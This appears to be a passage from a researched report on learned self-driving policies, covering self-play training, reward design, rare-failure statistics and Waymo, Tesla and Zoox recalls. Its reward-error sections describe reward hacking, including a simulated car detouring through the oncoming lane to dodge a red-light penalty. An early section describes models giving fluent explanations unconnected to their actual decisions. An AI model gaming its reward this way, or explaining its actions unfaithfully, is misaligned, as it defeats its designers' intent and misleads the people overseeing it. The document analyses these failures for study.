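Waymo could test Dolgov's explanation by deleting the laser returns from under the bus and replaying the log. If the car no longer slowed or steered wider, its response depended on those returns. If it still did both, it may simply have learned to give stopped buses more room.

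### Explanations produced by the model

Saliency maps, a common kind of explanation, highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. They are an alternative to replays, which take work, but Chen and colleagues consider them limited in what they reveal and hard to check. For example, a bright patch over a pedestrian doesn't show whether the policy was responding to the person or to the crossing beneath them. In the same survey, Chen and colleagues express similar doubts about maps of a network's attention weights, which show how much weight the network gives to each part of its input.

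Some end-to-end networks also output a readable list of detected objects, but in most systems that Chen and colleagues reviewed, these outputs had no explicit effect on the final driving decision. The list can therefore include a pedestrian even when the car stops for another reason.

Written explanations are the most persuasive and perhaps the easiest to misread. Some researchers train networks on driving videos paired with written explanations to output both a driving command and a sentence such as "stopping for a pedestrian". The network learns to match its command to what the driver did and its sentence to what a person wrote. Unless the developers add a further constraint, the sentence need not describe what produced the command. Model A could brake because of its dashboard light and still output a fluent sentence about the pedestrian. Atakishiyev and colleagues warn that large language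 models can give "authoritative but incorrect explanations", with serious consequences for judging safety on real roads.

An explanation can still be useful when it reports a value that the planner actually uses, even if that value is wrong. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss an experiment in which security researchers stuck a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read it as 85 mph and accelerated. If the dashboard had given the 85 mph limit as the reason for accelerating, an attentive driver could have noticed the mistake and intervened.

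One proposal is to keep a log of a self-driving car's actions and its explanations for them, to help investigate crashes without witnesses, such as one in which an empty car hits a child. If the explanations don't reflect the real causes, the log could mislead investigators. The sensor recordings and the exact software version would be more valuable, because investigators could use them to replay the crash with changes.

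Developers could measure how reliable the written explanations are. They could take 200 stops that the network attributed to a pedestrian and 200 that it attributed to something else while a pedestrian was nearby, then remove the pedestrian from all 400 and rerun them. If the car drove on in 180 of the first group and 20 of the second, the explanations would be a good guide to what the policy was responding to. If it drove on equally often in both groups, they would be worthless as evidence of this.

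## What self-play and reward training invent

A policy trained only by reinforcement learning doesn't copy human drivers, so it can't pick up habits such as rolling stops from them. It learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward in its simulator. Supporters expect this to produce better driving than people demonstrate, while sceptics expect the policy to exploit gaps in the scoring. Researchers have reported both outcomes, almost entirely in simulation.

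### Gigaflow

The best-known attempt to teach driving without human data is Gigaflow, a simulator and training system from researchers at Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes how it runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on a single machine with eight graphics processors. It simulates 42 years of driving in an hour because it represents vehicles as moving boxes and never draws a camera image. A full training run takes less than ten days and covers 1.6 billion km. At the reported cost of under $5 per million km, that comes to less than $8,000.

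Road users start at random places on a synthetic map and try to reach random destinations. The software stretches, skews and mirrors eight such maps into 128 versions. The same network controls every car, lorry, bicycle and pedestrian. It receives the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users but not their destinations. The reward has nine terms.

| Term | What it applies to | Size |
|---|---|---|
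| Goal | Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Collision | Hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | −(0 to 3), and a further −0.1 for each m/s of speed |
| Off-road | Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) |
| Red light | Crossing the stop line on red | −(0 to 1) |
| Comfort | Exceeding limits on acceleration or jerk | −(0 to 0.1) per limit |
| Lane | Facing along the lane and staying near its centre | Small rewards and penalties |
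| Velocity | Moving along the lane at over 2.5 m/s | Up to +0.0025 a second |
| Reverse | Driving backwards | −(0.00025 to 0.0075) a second |
| Time | Every moment the vehicle is moving | −0.000025 a second |

This reward contains several rules of the road, though Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call it minimalistic. The policy keeps to its lane and waits at red lights because it loses points if it doesn't. But the reward includes nothing about merging, giving way or getting out of a blocked street.

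The ranges in the table produce different types of driver. At the start of each run, the software draws new values for each road user and gives them to the network as an input. A car with a collision penalty near zero takes risks, one with a low red-light penalty is likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. No car can detect another's settings, so the policy has to handle neighbours with unknown driving styles. The software also intermittently blinds up to 5 per cent of road users to other vehicles, and causes up to 10 per cent to brake sharply at random moments, which discourages the policy from relying on others to drive sensibly.

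The cars learned to merge gradually. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. After 100 million training steps (a step is one move by one road user), the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. At 5 billion they could merge, though cars in the leftmost lane usually failed. At 100 billion, or about 90 million km of driving, all of them got through reliably. In ordinary training traffic, the cars also took turns at merges, made their way through crowded roundabouts and made multi-point turns to escape a blocked road. A compact car made a U-turn where a larger one needed a three-point turn.

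Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one policy, without further training, on three simulated public benchmarks. On nuPlan it scored 93.8 out of 100, against 92.2 for the best earlier method. On a standard set of routes in CARLA it scored 93, against 90. On Waymax, which starts from scenes that Waymo's cars recorded, it had a collision in 0.43 per cent of scenarios, compared with 4.59 per cent for a policy based on behaviour cloning. The researchers reviewed all 202 collisions on nuPlan and Waymax themselves and published the videos. They judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

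The results are strong, but the paper's claim that the policy drove "amidst human drivers" is somewhat overstated. On nuPlan and Waymax, the other vehicles start from recorded positions, and a formula then sets their speed. In CARLA, the policy received the exact position of everything around it, as did the program it beat. The policy also trained on variants of CARLA's maps, so the roads in CARLA were probably more like its training roads than those in the other two benchmarks were.

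In a separate simulator test, every other road user was a copy of the policy set to drive cautiously, and there were none of the random disturbances used in training. The policy drove more than 3 million km on average between incidents. The paper sets this beside the human record in the United States, about one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. The simulator figure is not comparable to a crash rate on real roads, because it measures how well cautious copies of the policy avoid incidents with one another.

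### Conventions that form among copies

Earlier, much smaller experiments better explain where such cooperation comes from. In *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, Tang (2020) trained a policy on only the zipper merge, where two streams of traffic share a short stretch of road and some cars in each need to cross to the other side. The two-dimensional simulation took the road's shape from a satellite image and included up to ten other cars. At first, rules controlled all of these cars, and the policy adapted too closely to their particular behaviour. Tang therefore kept adding earlier versions of the policy to the traffic. The share of successful merges rose from 63 to over 98 per cent.

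Tang's cars learned to give way, overtake and use their turn signals. A car received a small penalty for keeping a signal on, so it had a reason to signal only when it helped. The rule-based cars in the same traffic also signalled, which probably helped the signals keep their usual meaning.

*Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020) studied the conditions under which road rules form. The cars earned +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, with small penalties for jerky control and slow progress. Unlike Gigaflow's reward, this one has no terms for lanes or traffic lights. Each car measured distances with a simulated laser scanner, and the researchers could degrade the scanner by deleting some of its readings.

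The number of cars and the quality of their sensors mattered most. A car alone at a junction has no reason to obey a traffic light, and one that can measure everything around it precisely can often cross safely on red. With more cars and more missing sensor readings, the cars obeyed the light more often, because it gave them information they could no longer work out for themselves. Lane-following also depended on both factors. When there were few cars, they circled the junction as if it were a roundabout, and when there were more, they kept to two lanes on the right-hand side of the road. They followed lanes more consistently when a quarter or half of the readings were deleted, but deleting three-quarters prevented the policy from learning properly.

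On this evidence, some traffic rules are good solutions to a problem that drivers share, and a policy can find them without being told, which supports the optimistic view of self-play. But the cars had no way to discover which version of a rule people use. Pal and colleagues note that driving on the left works just as well as driving on the right. They also gave the cars the traffic light's state as one of three numbers, with no colours, and watched the trained cars to find out which number the cars treated as red.

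### Why the same convention can fail among people

Three signals can stand for red, yellow and green in six ways. Copies of a policy that train together can drive safely with any of the six, provided they all use the same one. A researcher can relabel the signals afterwards, but a car on a real street has to start with the assignment that people use.

A less obvious case arises when the car behind the delivery van from earlier and an oncoming car reach the gap together. The copies might learn that the blocked car goes first or that it waits, and both conventions score the same in self-play. Under Britain's Highway Code, the blocked driver should wait. If the copies have learned the opposite, a blocked policy car pulls out just as a human comes through, and an oncoming policy car stops for a human who has also stopped. Neither problem lowers the self-play score, because no car in self-play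 follows the human rule.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found mismatches of this kind when they tried to build a system like Gigaflow. They trained the policy on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run it on a real car. In 63 simulated tests, two copies of it approached a junction or roundabout on course to collide, one on the main road and the other on a side road with a give-way line. None collided, but in 59 per cent of the tests the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the give-way lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one test. The copies had evidently settled who would go first in some other way, which a human on the main road would not expect.

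When the same policy drove among CARLA's rule-based cars, it sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming the other way. The passing car and the oncoming car then braked and stayed stopped, blocking the road until the run ended.

Sisask and colleagues' policy often didn't stop for pedestrians. When someone was waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39 per cent of tests. When someone was already walking across, it stopped in only 14 per cent, drove through behind them in 71 per cent and cut across in front in 15 per cent. Passing behind a pedestrian avoids a collision and loses little time, so the reward favours it. However, the simulated pedestrians walked along fixed paths and couldn't hesitate or step back as a frightened person might.

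### Errors in the reward

Some undesirable behaviour comes from the reward itself. In Sisask and colleagues' simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and a car loses points for crossing it. The policy sometimes used the oncoming lane to drive round the line and continued through the junction without a penalty. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the car does what the formula rewards but defeats the formula's purpose.

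The penalties used in testing help explain why the detour was worthwhile. Crossing the line on red carried a penalty of 1 point, while driving against the direction of a lane carried about 0.25 points a second. Two seconds in the oncoming lane would therefore incur half the penalty of crossing the line, and would save the wait. The researchers suggest an extra penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red, which should close this particular loophole.

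Of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed in CARLA, about 16 per cent were detours of this kind. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA and the training reward defined a violation differently. CARLA counts a violation if the light changes when a car has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction, and the training reward did not.

The policy also scored far below Gigaflow overall, with 29 against 93 on the same standard CARLA routes. It was about a tenth of the size and had trained on 57 years of driving, compared with about 9,500. Sisask and colleagues can't explain why Gigaflow almost never ran red lights, since as far as they know it modelled lights and penalties in much the same way. Gigaflow's much longer training may explain it, but they didn't test that.

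Gigaflow's designers also had to deal with an incentive to run long red lights. Reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, and in Gigaflow each step of 0.3 seconds multiplies them by 0.999. A reward of 1 just beyond a red light is worth 0.97 after a wait of 10 seconds and 0.82 after a minute. If the penalty for running the light is 0.1, the best choice is to wait 10 seconds but not a minute. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights in training to 10 seconds, so a car with a substantial penalty for running them never gained by doing so. The policy has no memory of how long it has been waiting, and the researchers found it also waited at much longer lights in the benchmarks.

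*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) looked for errors like these across published research. It proposed eight simple checks for a driving reward and found flaws in nearly all the rewards examined. One check compares the risk that the reward makes worth taking with the risk people take when they drive.

Suppose a policy earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 20 for a collision. If it has a collision every d kilometres on average, its expected score per kilometre is

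1 − 20/d

Under this reward, a parked car scores zero, and driving scores higher whenever collisions are more than 20 km apart. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one crash per 24,800 km for human drivers in San Francisco, a demanding place to drive. A policy that crashed 1,000 times as often would still score higher by driving than by staying parked.

The same reward can also favour speed over safety. Policy A covers 1 km a minute with a collision every 1,000 km, and policy B covers 2 km a minute with a collision every 100 km. Each minute, A earns 1 point and loses an average of 0.02, for a net 0.98. B earns 2 and loses 0.4, for a net 1.6. If every run lasts the same time, training will favour B, although it crashes 20 times as often per minute.

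One fix is a larger penalty. With a penalty of 24,800 points, driving scores higher than parking only if the policy crashes less often than San Francisco's drivers. But a policy that still crashes every kilometre early in training will then learn to stay parked, and may never drive enough to improve. Tang dealt with a milder version of this problem by starting the collision penalty at 100 points and raising it to 500 over the first 1,000 network updates.

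Even that final value looks lax under Knox and colleagues' check. Tang's policy earned 100 points for a successful merge. By the calculation used earlier for passing the van, and ignoring smaller terms, attempting the merge had a positive expected reward whenever the risk of a collision was below one in six. The policy still succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time, because a policy that can merge safely scores higher than one that can't. A lax reward does harm where some risk is unavoidable, such as a short merge in heavy traffic, because it favours merging when the policy ought to wait.

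### Teaching a racing agent manners

Sony AI built GT Sophy to race in the video game Gran Turismo, and Wurman and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2022. They rewarded the agent for progress round the track and for overtaking. It learned to follow in another car's slipstream and pull out to pass, to take a different line through a corner to get back ahead of a rival, and to defend its position. The developers set up situations for it to practise some of these skills, but they did not script the moves.

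A reward for speed and position alone would also encourage the agent to push rivals off the track. The developers therefore penalised it for collisions, with separate penalties for running into the car ahead and for other contact that was probably its fault. These penalties were hard to balance, because an agent penalised for every touch, whoever caused it, may give way to any opponent who drives straight at it, while one penalised only when it is clearly to blame may learn to force opponents aside. In human racing, stewards use judgement to decide who is at fault, and that judgement is difficult to turn into a formula.

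The result is impressive, but it comes from a game. Success also means something different in racing than in ordinary driving. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that self-play has mostly succeeded in variants of zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and that driving is probably not one.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

One remedy is to add reward terms until the cars drive acceptably, as Gigaflow's designers did with nine terms. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) consider this approach laborious and brittle. They used a minimal reward, with +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and a small amount of human driving data to teach the cars driving conventions.

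Their method has two stages. They first train a policy by behaviour cloning on a short set of recordings and freeze it. They then train a second policy by self-play, with a penalty for differing from the first:

penalty = λ × Σ τ(a) ln(τ(a) / π(a))

The sum runs over all possible actions a. τ(a) is the probability that the frozen policy gives to an action in the current situation, π(a) is the probability that the new policy gives to it, and λ sets how much the difference counts. Suppose that, beside the van, the frozen policy waits with probability 0.8 and goes with probability 0.2. If the new policy waits with probability 0.2, the sum is 0.83. If it waits with probability 0.7, the sum is 0.03. Training can therefore move the new policy away from the human example where this earns enough extra reward, but it does not favour a strange convention that scores no better.

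The penalty applies in every situation the new policy reaches, including ones no human driver encountered. This helps with the drift that occurs in plain imitation, although the frozen policy's outputs may be a poor reference in those unfamiliar situations.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies in 10,000 recorded scenes kept out of training. In each scene, a policy drove one car while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. They also tested SMART, a leading imitation method, for comparison.

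| Method | Human demonstrations | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with human data | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human data | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play training cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The collisions were also milder. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, the point above which serious injuries become much more likely, fell from 23 per cent to 2 per cent. Cars trained by self-play alone rushed, finishing a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for cars trained with human data. In the videos, they drive through narrow gaps where the cars trained with human data wait.

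The paper gives less attention to the last column, which shows that cars trained with human data left the road about twice as often as those trained without it. The combined rate of collisions and leaving the road fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 per cent. Hitting another road user is usually worse than clipping the edge of the road, so the reduction in collisions may justify the increase in cars leaving the road.

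The thirty-minute figure also covers only the demonstrations. The road layouts, starting positions and destinations in the simulated scenes came from Waymo's recordings, and the policy practised in those scenes for the equivalent of about 63 years. A developer would need more than half an hour of recordings to repeat this training in a new country.

As in ChauffeurNet's replays, the recorded drivers couldn't respond to the car, so the test doesn't show whether people could cope with the policy. Cornelisse and colleagues found that policies trained directly against such recordings had even lower at-fault collision rates, 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, but did worse than self-play policies when driving among copies of themselves. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the rate for self-play with human data rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how well these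 results would carry over to roads.

Other teams have used human driving in different ways to keep self-play realistic. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving, and warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to an unfamiliar city through self-play on a map of that city. The policy can learn the city's junctions from the map, but little about how assertively people there merge.

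### From simulation towards the road

Two systems from 2026 address gaps between Gigaflow and a usable car. The first is TerraZero, from Applied Intuition, which makes simulation software. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, object that Gigaflow's scenes leave out much of what a car meets on a street, such as roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. They take real road layouts from public datasets, add these hazards at random and train by self-play without demonstrations. They report that one policy leads on two simulated tests, the standard nuPlan test and InterPlan, a harder set of unusual situations.

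Wu and colleagues also report that left-hand driving emerged "without explicit supervision". This is a weaker form of emergence than the lanes that formed in Pal and colleagues' experiment, because TerraZero's simulator identifies the direction of each lane and penalises cars for driving against it. The policy had to apply what it had learned to roads where traffic keeps left, which is a useful ability, but it did not have to work out which side to drive on.

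Gigaflow and TerraZero give the policy a tidy description of its surroundings, but a real car has to work from its sensors. In the second system, *DriveZero* (2026), the carmaker Xiaomi first trains a "teacher" by reinforcement learning with exact information about each scene, then trains a second network to produce the teacher's paths from camera images alone. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains a policy on images, but has it drive among copies of itself while it learns.

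DriveZero's reward guards against one kind of exploitation, in which a car makes up for a fault such as tailgating with good driving in other respects, such as a smooth ride. The reward is the product of six ratings, each between 0 and 1, for different aspects of driving. A car that is perfect on five aspects but scores zero on the sixth gets a reward of 0, whereas it would get 0.83 if the ratings were averaged.

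The camera-only network scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, a public benchmark, and the recorded human driver scored 94.8, so the network satisfied the benchmark's formula slightly better. NAVSIM's traffic doesn't react to the car, so the score is weak evidence of how the two would compare when negotiating with other drivers for a gap.

DriveZero's teacher normally trains among rule-based cars and replayed recordings. When Xiaomi added self-play by replacing some of the rule-based cars with copies of the policy, the teacher's nuPlan scores hardly improved. Xiaomi attributes the small gain to the benchmark, where the other cars follow a formula, so interacting more naturally doesn't raise the score. It still uses self-play for the version it intends for real roads, because rule-based and replayed traffic doesn't respond to a car the way real drivers do.

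## What tests and mileage can show about rare behaviour

The developer of any learned driving policy has to decide when it has driven long enough without dangerous unexpected behaviour. The most worrying behaviour may be so rare that it doesn't appear in any test of ordinary length. The view that learned driving can work within tested limits therefore depends on whether developers can find such behaviour before it hurts anyone.

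### The arithmetic of not seeing something

If a behaviour occurs r times per mile on average, and each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving n miles without it is about

e^(−rn)

This falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. After n miles without the behaviour, a developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that its rate is below about 3/n. The table applies this to tests of different lengths, and to a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million miles.

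| Miles driven without the behaviour | Highest rate not ruled out | Chance of missing a once-in-10-million-mile behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | One in 333,000 miles | 90% |
| 10 million | One in 3.3 million miles | 37% |
| 30 million | One in 10 million miles | 5% |
| 100 million | One in 33 million miles | Less than 0.01% |

A behaviour that occurs on average once every 10 million miles will probably not appear in a million-mile test, but it should occur about ten times in a fleet that drives 100 million miles. Some behaviour will therefore first appear after release, in cars that carry passengers.

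The formula applies only if the software stays the same. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week in late 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). If a company with that mileage released new software every six weeks, each version would drive 12 million miles, which is enough to rule out only behaviour that occurs more than once every 4 million miles. Miles driven by older versions count only if the update did not change the relevant behaviour, which is difficult to establish for a trained network.

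The miles also have to include the situations being tested. A car that drives a million miles in July will meet few school buses. For behaviour around buses, n should be the number of encounters, and 300 encounters without a mistake would still be consistent with a failure rate of 1 per cent.

Most bad manoeuvres don't end in a crash. If a car hit one child for every 1,000 stopped school buses it passed, its developer would have many chances to notice the behaviour before anyone was hurt. But someone has to recognise it as wrong, and a monitoring system that flags only crashes and hard braking would probably miss a car that drives smoothly past a stopped bus.

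### Generating rare events

Simulation can supply rare situations in large numbers. The rate of a failure is the product of two quantities:

failures per mile = situations per mile × chance of failure in each situation

Road driving provides an estimate of how often a situation occurs, and simulation can provide an estimate of how often the car fails in it. Suppose a car meets a flooded road once in a million miles. If it handles 3,000 varied simulated floods without a failure, its chance of failure per flood is below 0.1 per cent, so it fails in a flood less than once in a billion miles. Establishing this on the road would take about 3 billion miles.

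In February 2026 Waymo announced a world model for this purpose, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates matching camera and lidar data, including for scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Engineers can change a scene by describing the change in words. Waymo's examples included a tornado and a flooded residential street.

The calculation above holds only if the simulated floods resemble real ones. If one real flood in 100 has a feature the simulator never reproduces, such as a reflection that hides the water's depth, and the car always fails when it meets that feature, the true failure rate is one per 100 million miles, ten times the supposed limit. More simulations of the same kind won't reveal these failures.

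Simulated people may also react differently from real ones, and engineers have to think of a situation before they can request it. They must also choose the right standard for passing. Two months after Waymo's announcement, one of its cars detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it detected the water.

Targeted tests, such as the roadworks scenarios in Safe2Drive, are still a much faster way to find known kinds of weakness than ordinary driving.

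### Waymo's crash rate

The strongest independent fleet study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that driverless Waymos had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. (Some press accounts give 65 per cent.)

The comparison was difficult because robotaxi companies have to report minor scrapes that people rarely report. The researchers removed these, along with duplicates and irrelevant incidents, leaving 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, according to IIHS. The human figures came from state records of police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles. People fail to report around half of all crashes, so the human rate is probably too low, which would make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is. But the researchers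 had to judge Waymo's crashes from descriptions the company wrote.

At the human rate, the same mileage would have produced about 200 crashes. Because chance affects a count of 64, the true reduction is probably between 59 and 75 per cent. Compared with the human rate, Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

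Teoh and colleagues also found that, per mile, Waymos were hit from behind 40 per cent less often than human-driven cars and ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often. The first finding weakens the criticism based on the high share of Waymo crashes in which the Waymo is hit from behind.

This is good evidence about ordinary crashes, but it can't show much about the rarest ones. The United States has slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over 50 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was below 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. The study also ends in 2024, and Waymo has changed its software many times since.

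Nobody can repeat the analysis for the other companies, because only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Even for Waymo, the researchers consider their method unsustainable as the number of reports grows.

### Tesla's collision figures

Tesla has far more miles to draw on, as its customers drove nearly 2 billion with FSD (Supervised) in 2025. It reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with the system, depending on the type of road, than for Teslas driven manually with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. It reports 71 to 90 per cent fewer than for Teslas without those features.

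Tesla's figures cover so many miles that chance is a minor problem, but selection bias may be a large one. Tesla separates the figures by type of road but, as it admits, not by driving conditions such as the weather. Drivers may switch the system on in easy conditions and take over in hard ones.

Suppose the system and a human driver are equally safe, with one crash per million miles in easy conditions and four in hard ones. If 90 per cent of the system's miles are easy, it averages 1.3 crashes per million miles. If only half of the manual miles are easy, the human averages 2.5. The system then appears 48 per cent safer, even though the two are equally safe in the same conditions. Collecting more miles with the same mix of conditions would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

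The figures also come from cars with a person supervising. Tesla itself attributes the collision results partly to the driver's ability to take over and to the monitoring that keeps drivers attentive. The figures therefore can't show what the policy would do if nobody corrected it.

Tesla's test fleet drove over 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system. By the 3/n rule, the rate of such collisions could still be as high as one in 264,000 miles. That is nearly twice the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers, which is about one in 515,000 miles. This comparison doesn't account for collisions that the supervising engineers may have prevented.

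Independent researchers have criticised a different set of figures, from an online safety report that Tesla linked to in the letter that began its Dutch application in November 2024. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that the researchers objected to the claim that the system is up to ten times safer than human drivers. They said that Tesla compared crashes severe enough to set off its airbags with national statistics that include milder ones. It also compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older and lacks newer safety technology. The comparison with manually driven Teslas avoids this second problem, but it does not correct for the selection of easier miles.

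The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, denied that Tesla had misled it and said it had relied partly on Tesla's data but had also run independent tests (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). Independent tests are a good answer to doubts about Tesla's honesty, but they are too short to find rare behaviour. At an average of 40 km/h, RDW's 3,000 hours of testing would cover 120,000 km. Even if no failures occurred, that distance would rule out only failure rates above one per 40,000 km.

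RDW added that about 40,000 Teslas had driven roughly 24 million km on Dutch roads without a significant incident. How much this proves depends on what counts as significant. If it includes every police-reported crash, human drivers would have had about 29 over that distance at the American rate, so having none would be impressive. If only deaths count, human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one, so the record is almost uninformative.

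### School buses

Several dangerous behaviours were discovered only after release. The best documented is Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo driving round a stopped bus. NPR reported that Austin's school district had recorded 19 illegal passes. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

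Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA, a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes drive on because its software determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

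This behaviour is emergent in the roboticists' original sense, since it came from the interaction of two parts that each had a sensible purpose. It also shows why mileage from earlier software can be misleading. NHTSA had inferred that earlier incidents were very likely from the fact that Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July 2025. But Waymo says the behaviour first appeared with the August release. If so, those miles could not have revealed it.

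The affected software was in wide use for about eight weeks, drove roughly 16 million miles in that time, and led to 12 citations. At that rate, a million-mile test would have missed the behaviour nearly half the time. The real rate was presumably higher, because police and bus cameras don't record every pass. But tests held outside school terms would have had little chance of finding the behaviour.

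Waymo's own monitoring identified the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. They updated the whole fleet by 17 November. No car had hit anyone, but children had already been exposed to the problem, and their safety had depended on the car's other precautions.

The fix did not end the illegal passes. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus whose red lights were flashing, then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. The policy had correctly stopped the car, and a person then overruled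 it, so retraining the policy would not have corrected the immediate mistake.

In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

A fix may have helped even if most of the incidents happened after it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the update and 25 in the 28 school weeks after it. Most would have happened after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to about 0.9. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs the number of encounters with stopped buses before and after the update, and the cause of each later failure.

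### Floods, closed lanes and smoke

On 20 April 2026, an empty self-driving car drove into floodwater in San Antonio and was swept into a creek. The recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The fleet may therefore have driven well over 100 million miles before this behaviour led to a recall, but few of those miles would have involved a deep flood on a fast road.

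Waymo temporarily restricted where its cars could drive when flooding was likely, while it worked on a permanent remedy. The restrictions failed within a month, when another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta on 20 May. Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reports that the company then suspended its service there. Waymo said that only this car needed recovery and that floods had briefly delayed "a handful" of others, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). More than two inches of rain had fallen during the afternoon rush hour. A limit based on forecasts and maps will fail if water rises somewhere unexpected, so the car still needs to stop when it detects a flood.

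A recall over freeway construction zones followed in July. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its cars had driven at speed into closed areas because they failed to recognise the closures, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In the San Francisco Bay Area, some drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo had updated the software on every driverless car by 29 June and returned to the freeways.

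This fix also failed, and eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then tightened its restrictions, but three more cars did so on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news report. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways elsewhere in the country too. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy and that nobody had been hurt.

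On the same day, Waymo filed a second recall that also covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In May, one of its cars had stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. Once they had gone, the car set off without permission and collided with another vehicle. Waymo found that the software did not reliably retain the officer's instruction while the officer was hidden. Waymo finished the software update on 6 November, too recently to judge whether it works.

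Zoox recalled 105 vehicles over a single event. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty cars drove through heavy smoke into a fire scene that had no cones around it. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed out under remote guidance. Zoox released an update on 15 July, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

A few weeks without another such event would be weak evidence that the update worked. The affected software had been on the road for about eight weeks when the event occurred. If such events happened once every eight weeks on average, there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in the next eight weeks, even with no improvement from the update. Replaying the fire scene with different amounts of smoke would be a much better test.

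None of the four recall reports establishes that a learned policy was at fault. All of them leave the cause field empty, though they describe elsewhere what the cars did. The school-bus report comes closest, because Waymo trains the networks that predict what others will do, and a change in prediction set off the behaviour. But Waymo doesn't say whether the new prediction method was learned, or whether the feature for priority vehicles was a written rule. In the flood case, the software had detected the water, which suggests the fault lay in the decision to continue, and that decision could have come from a trained network or a badly chosen speed rule.

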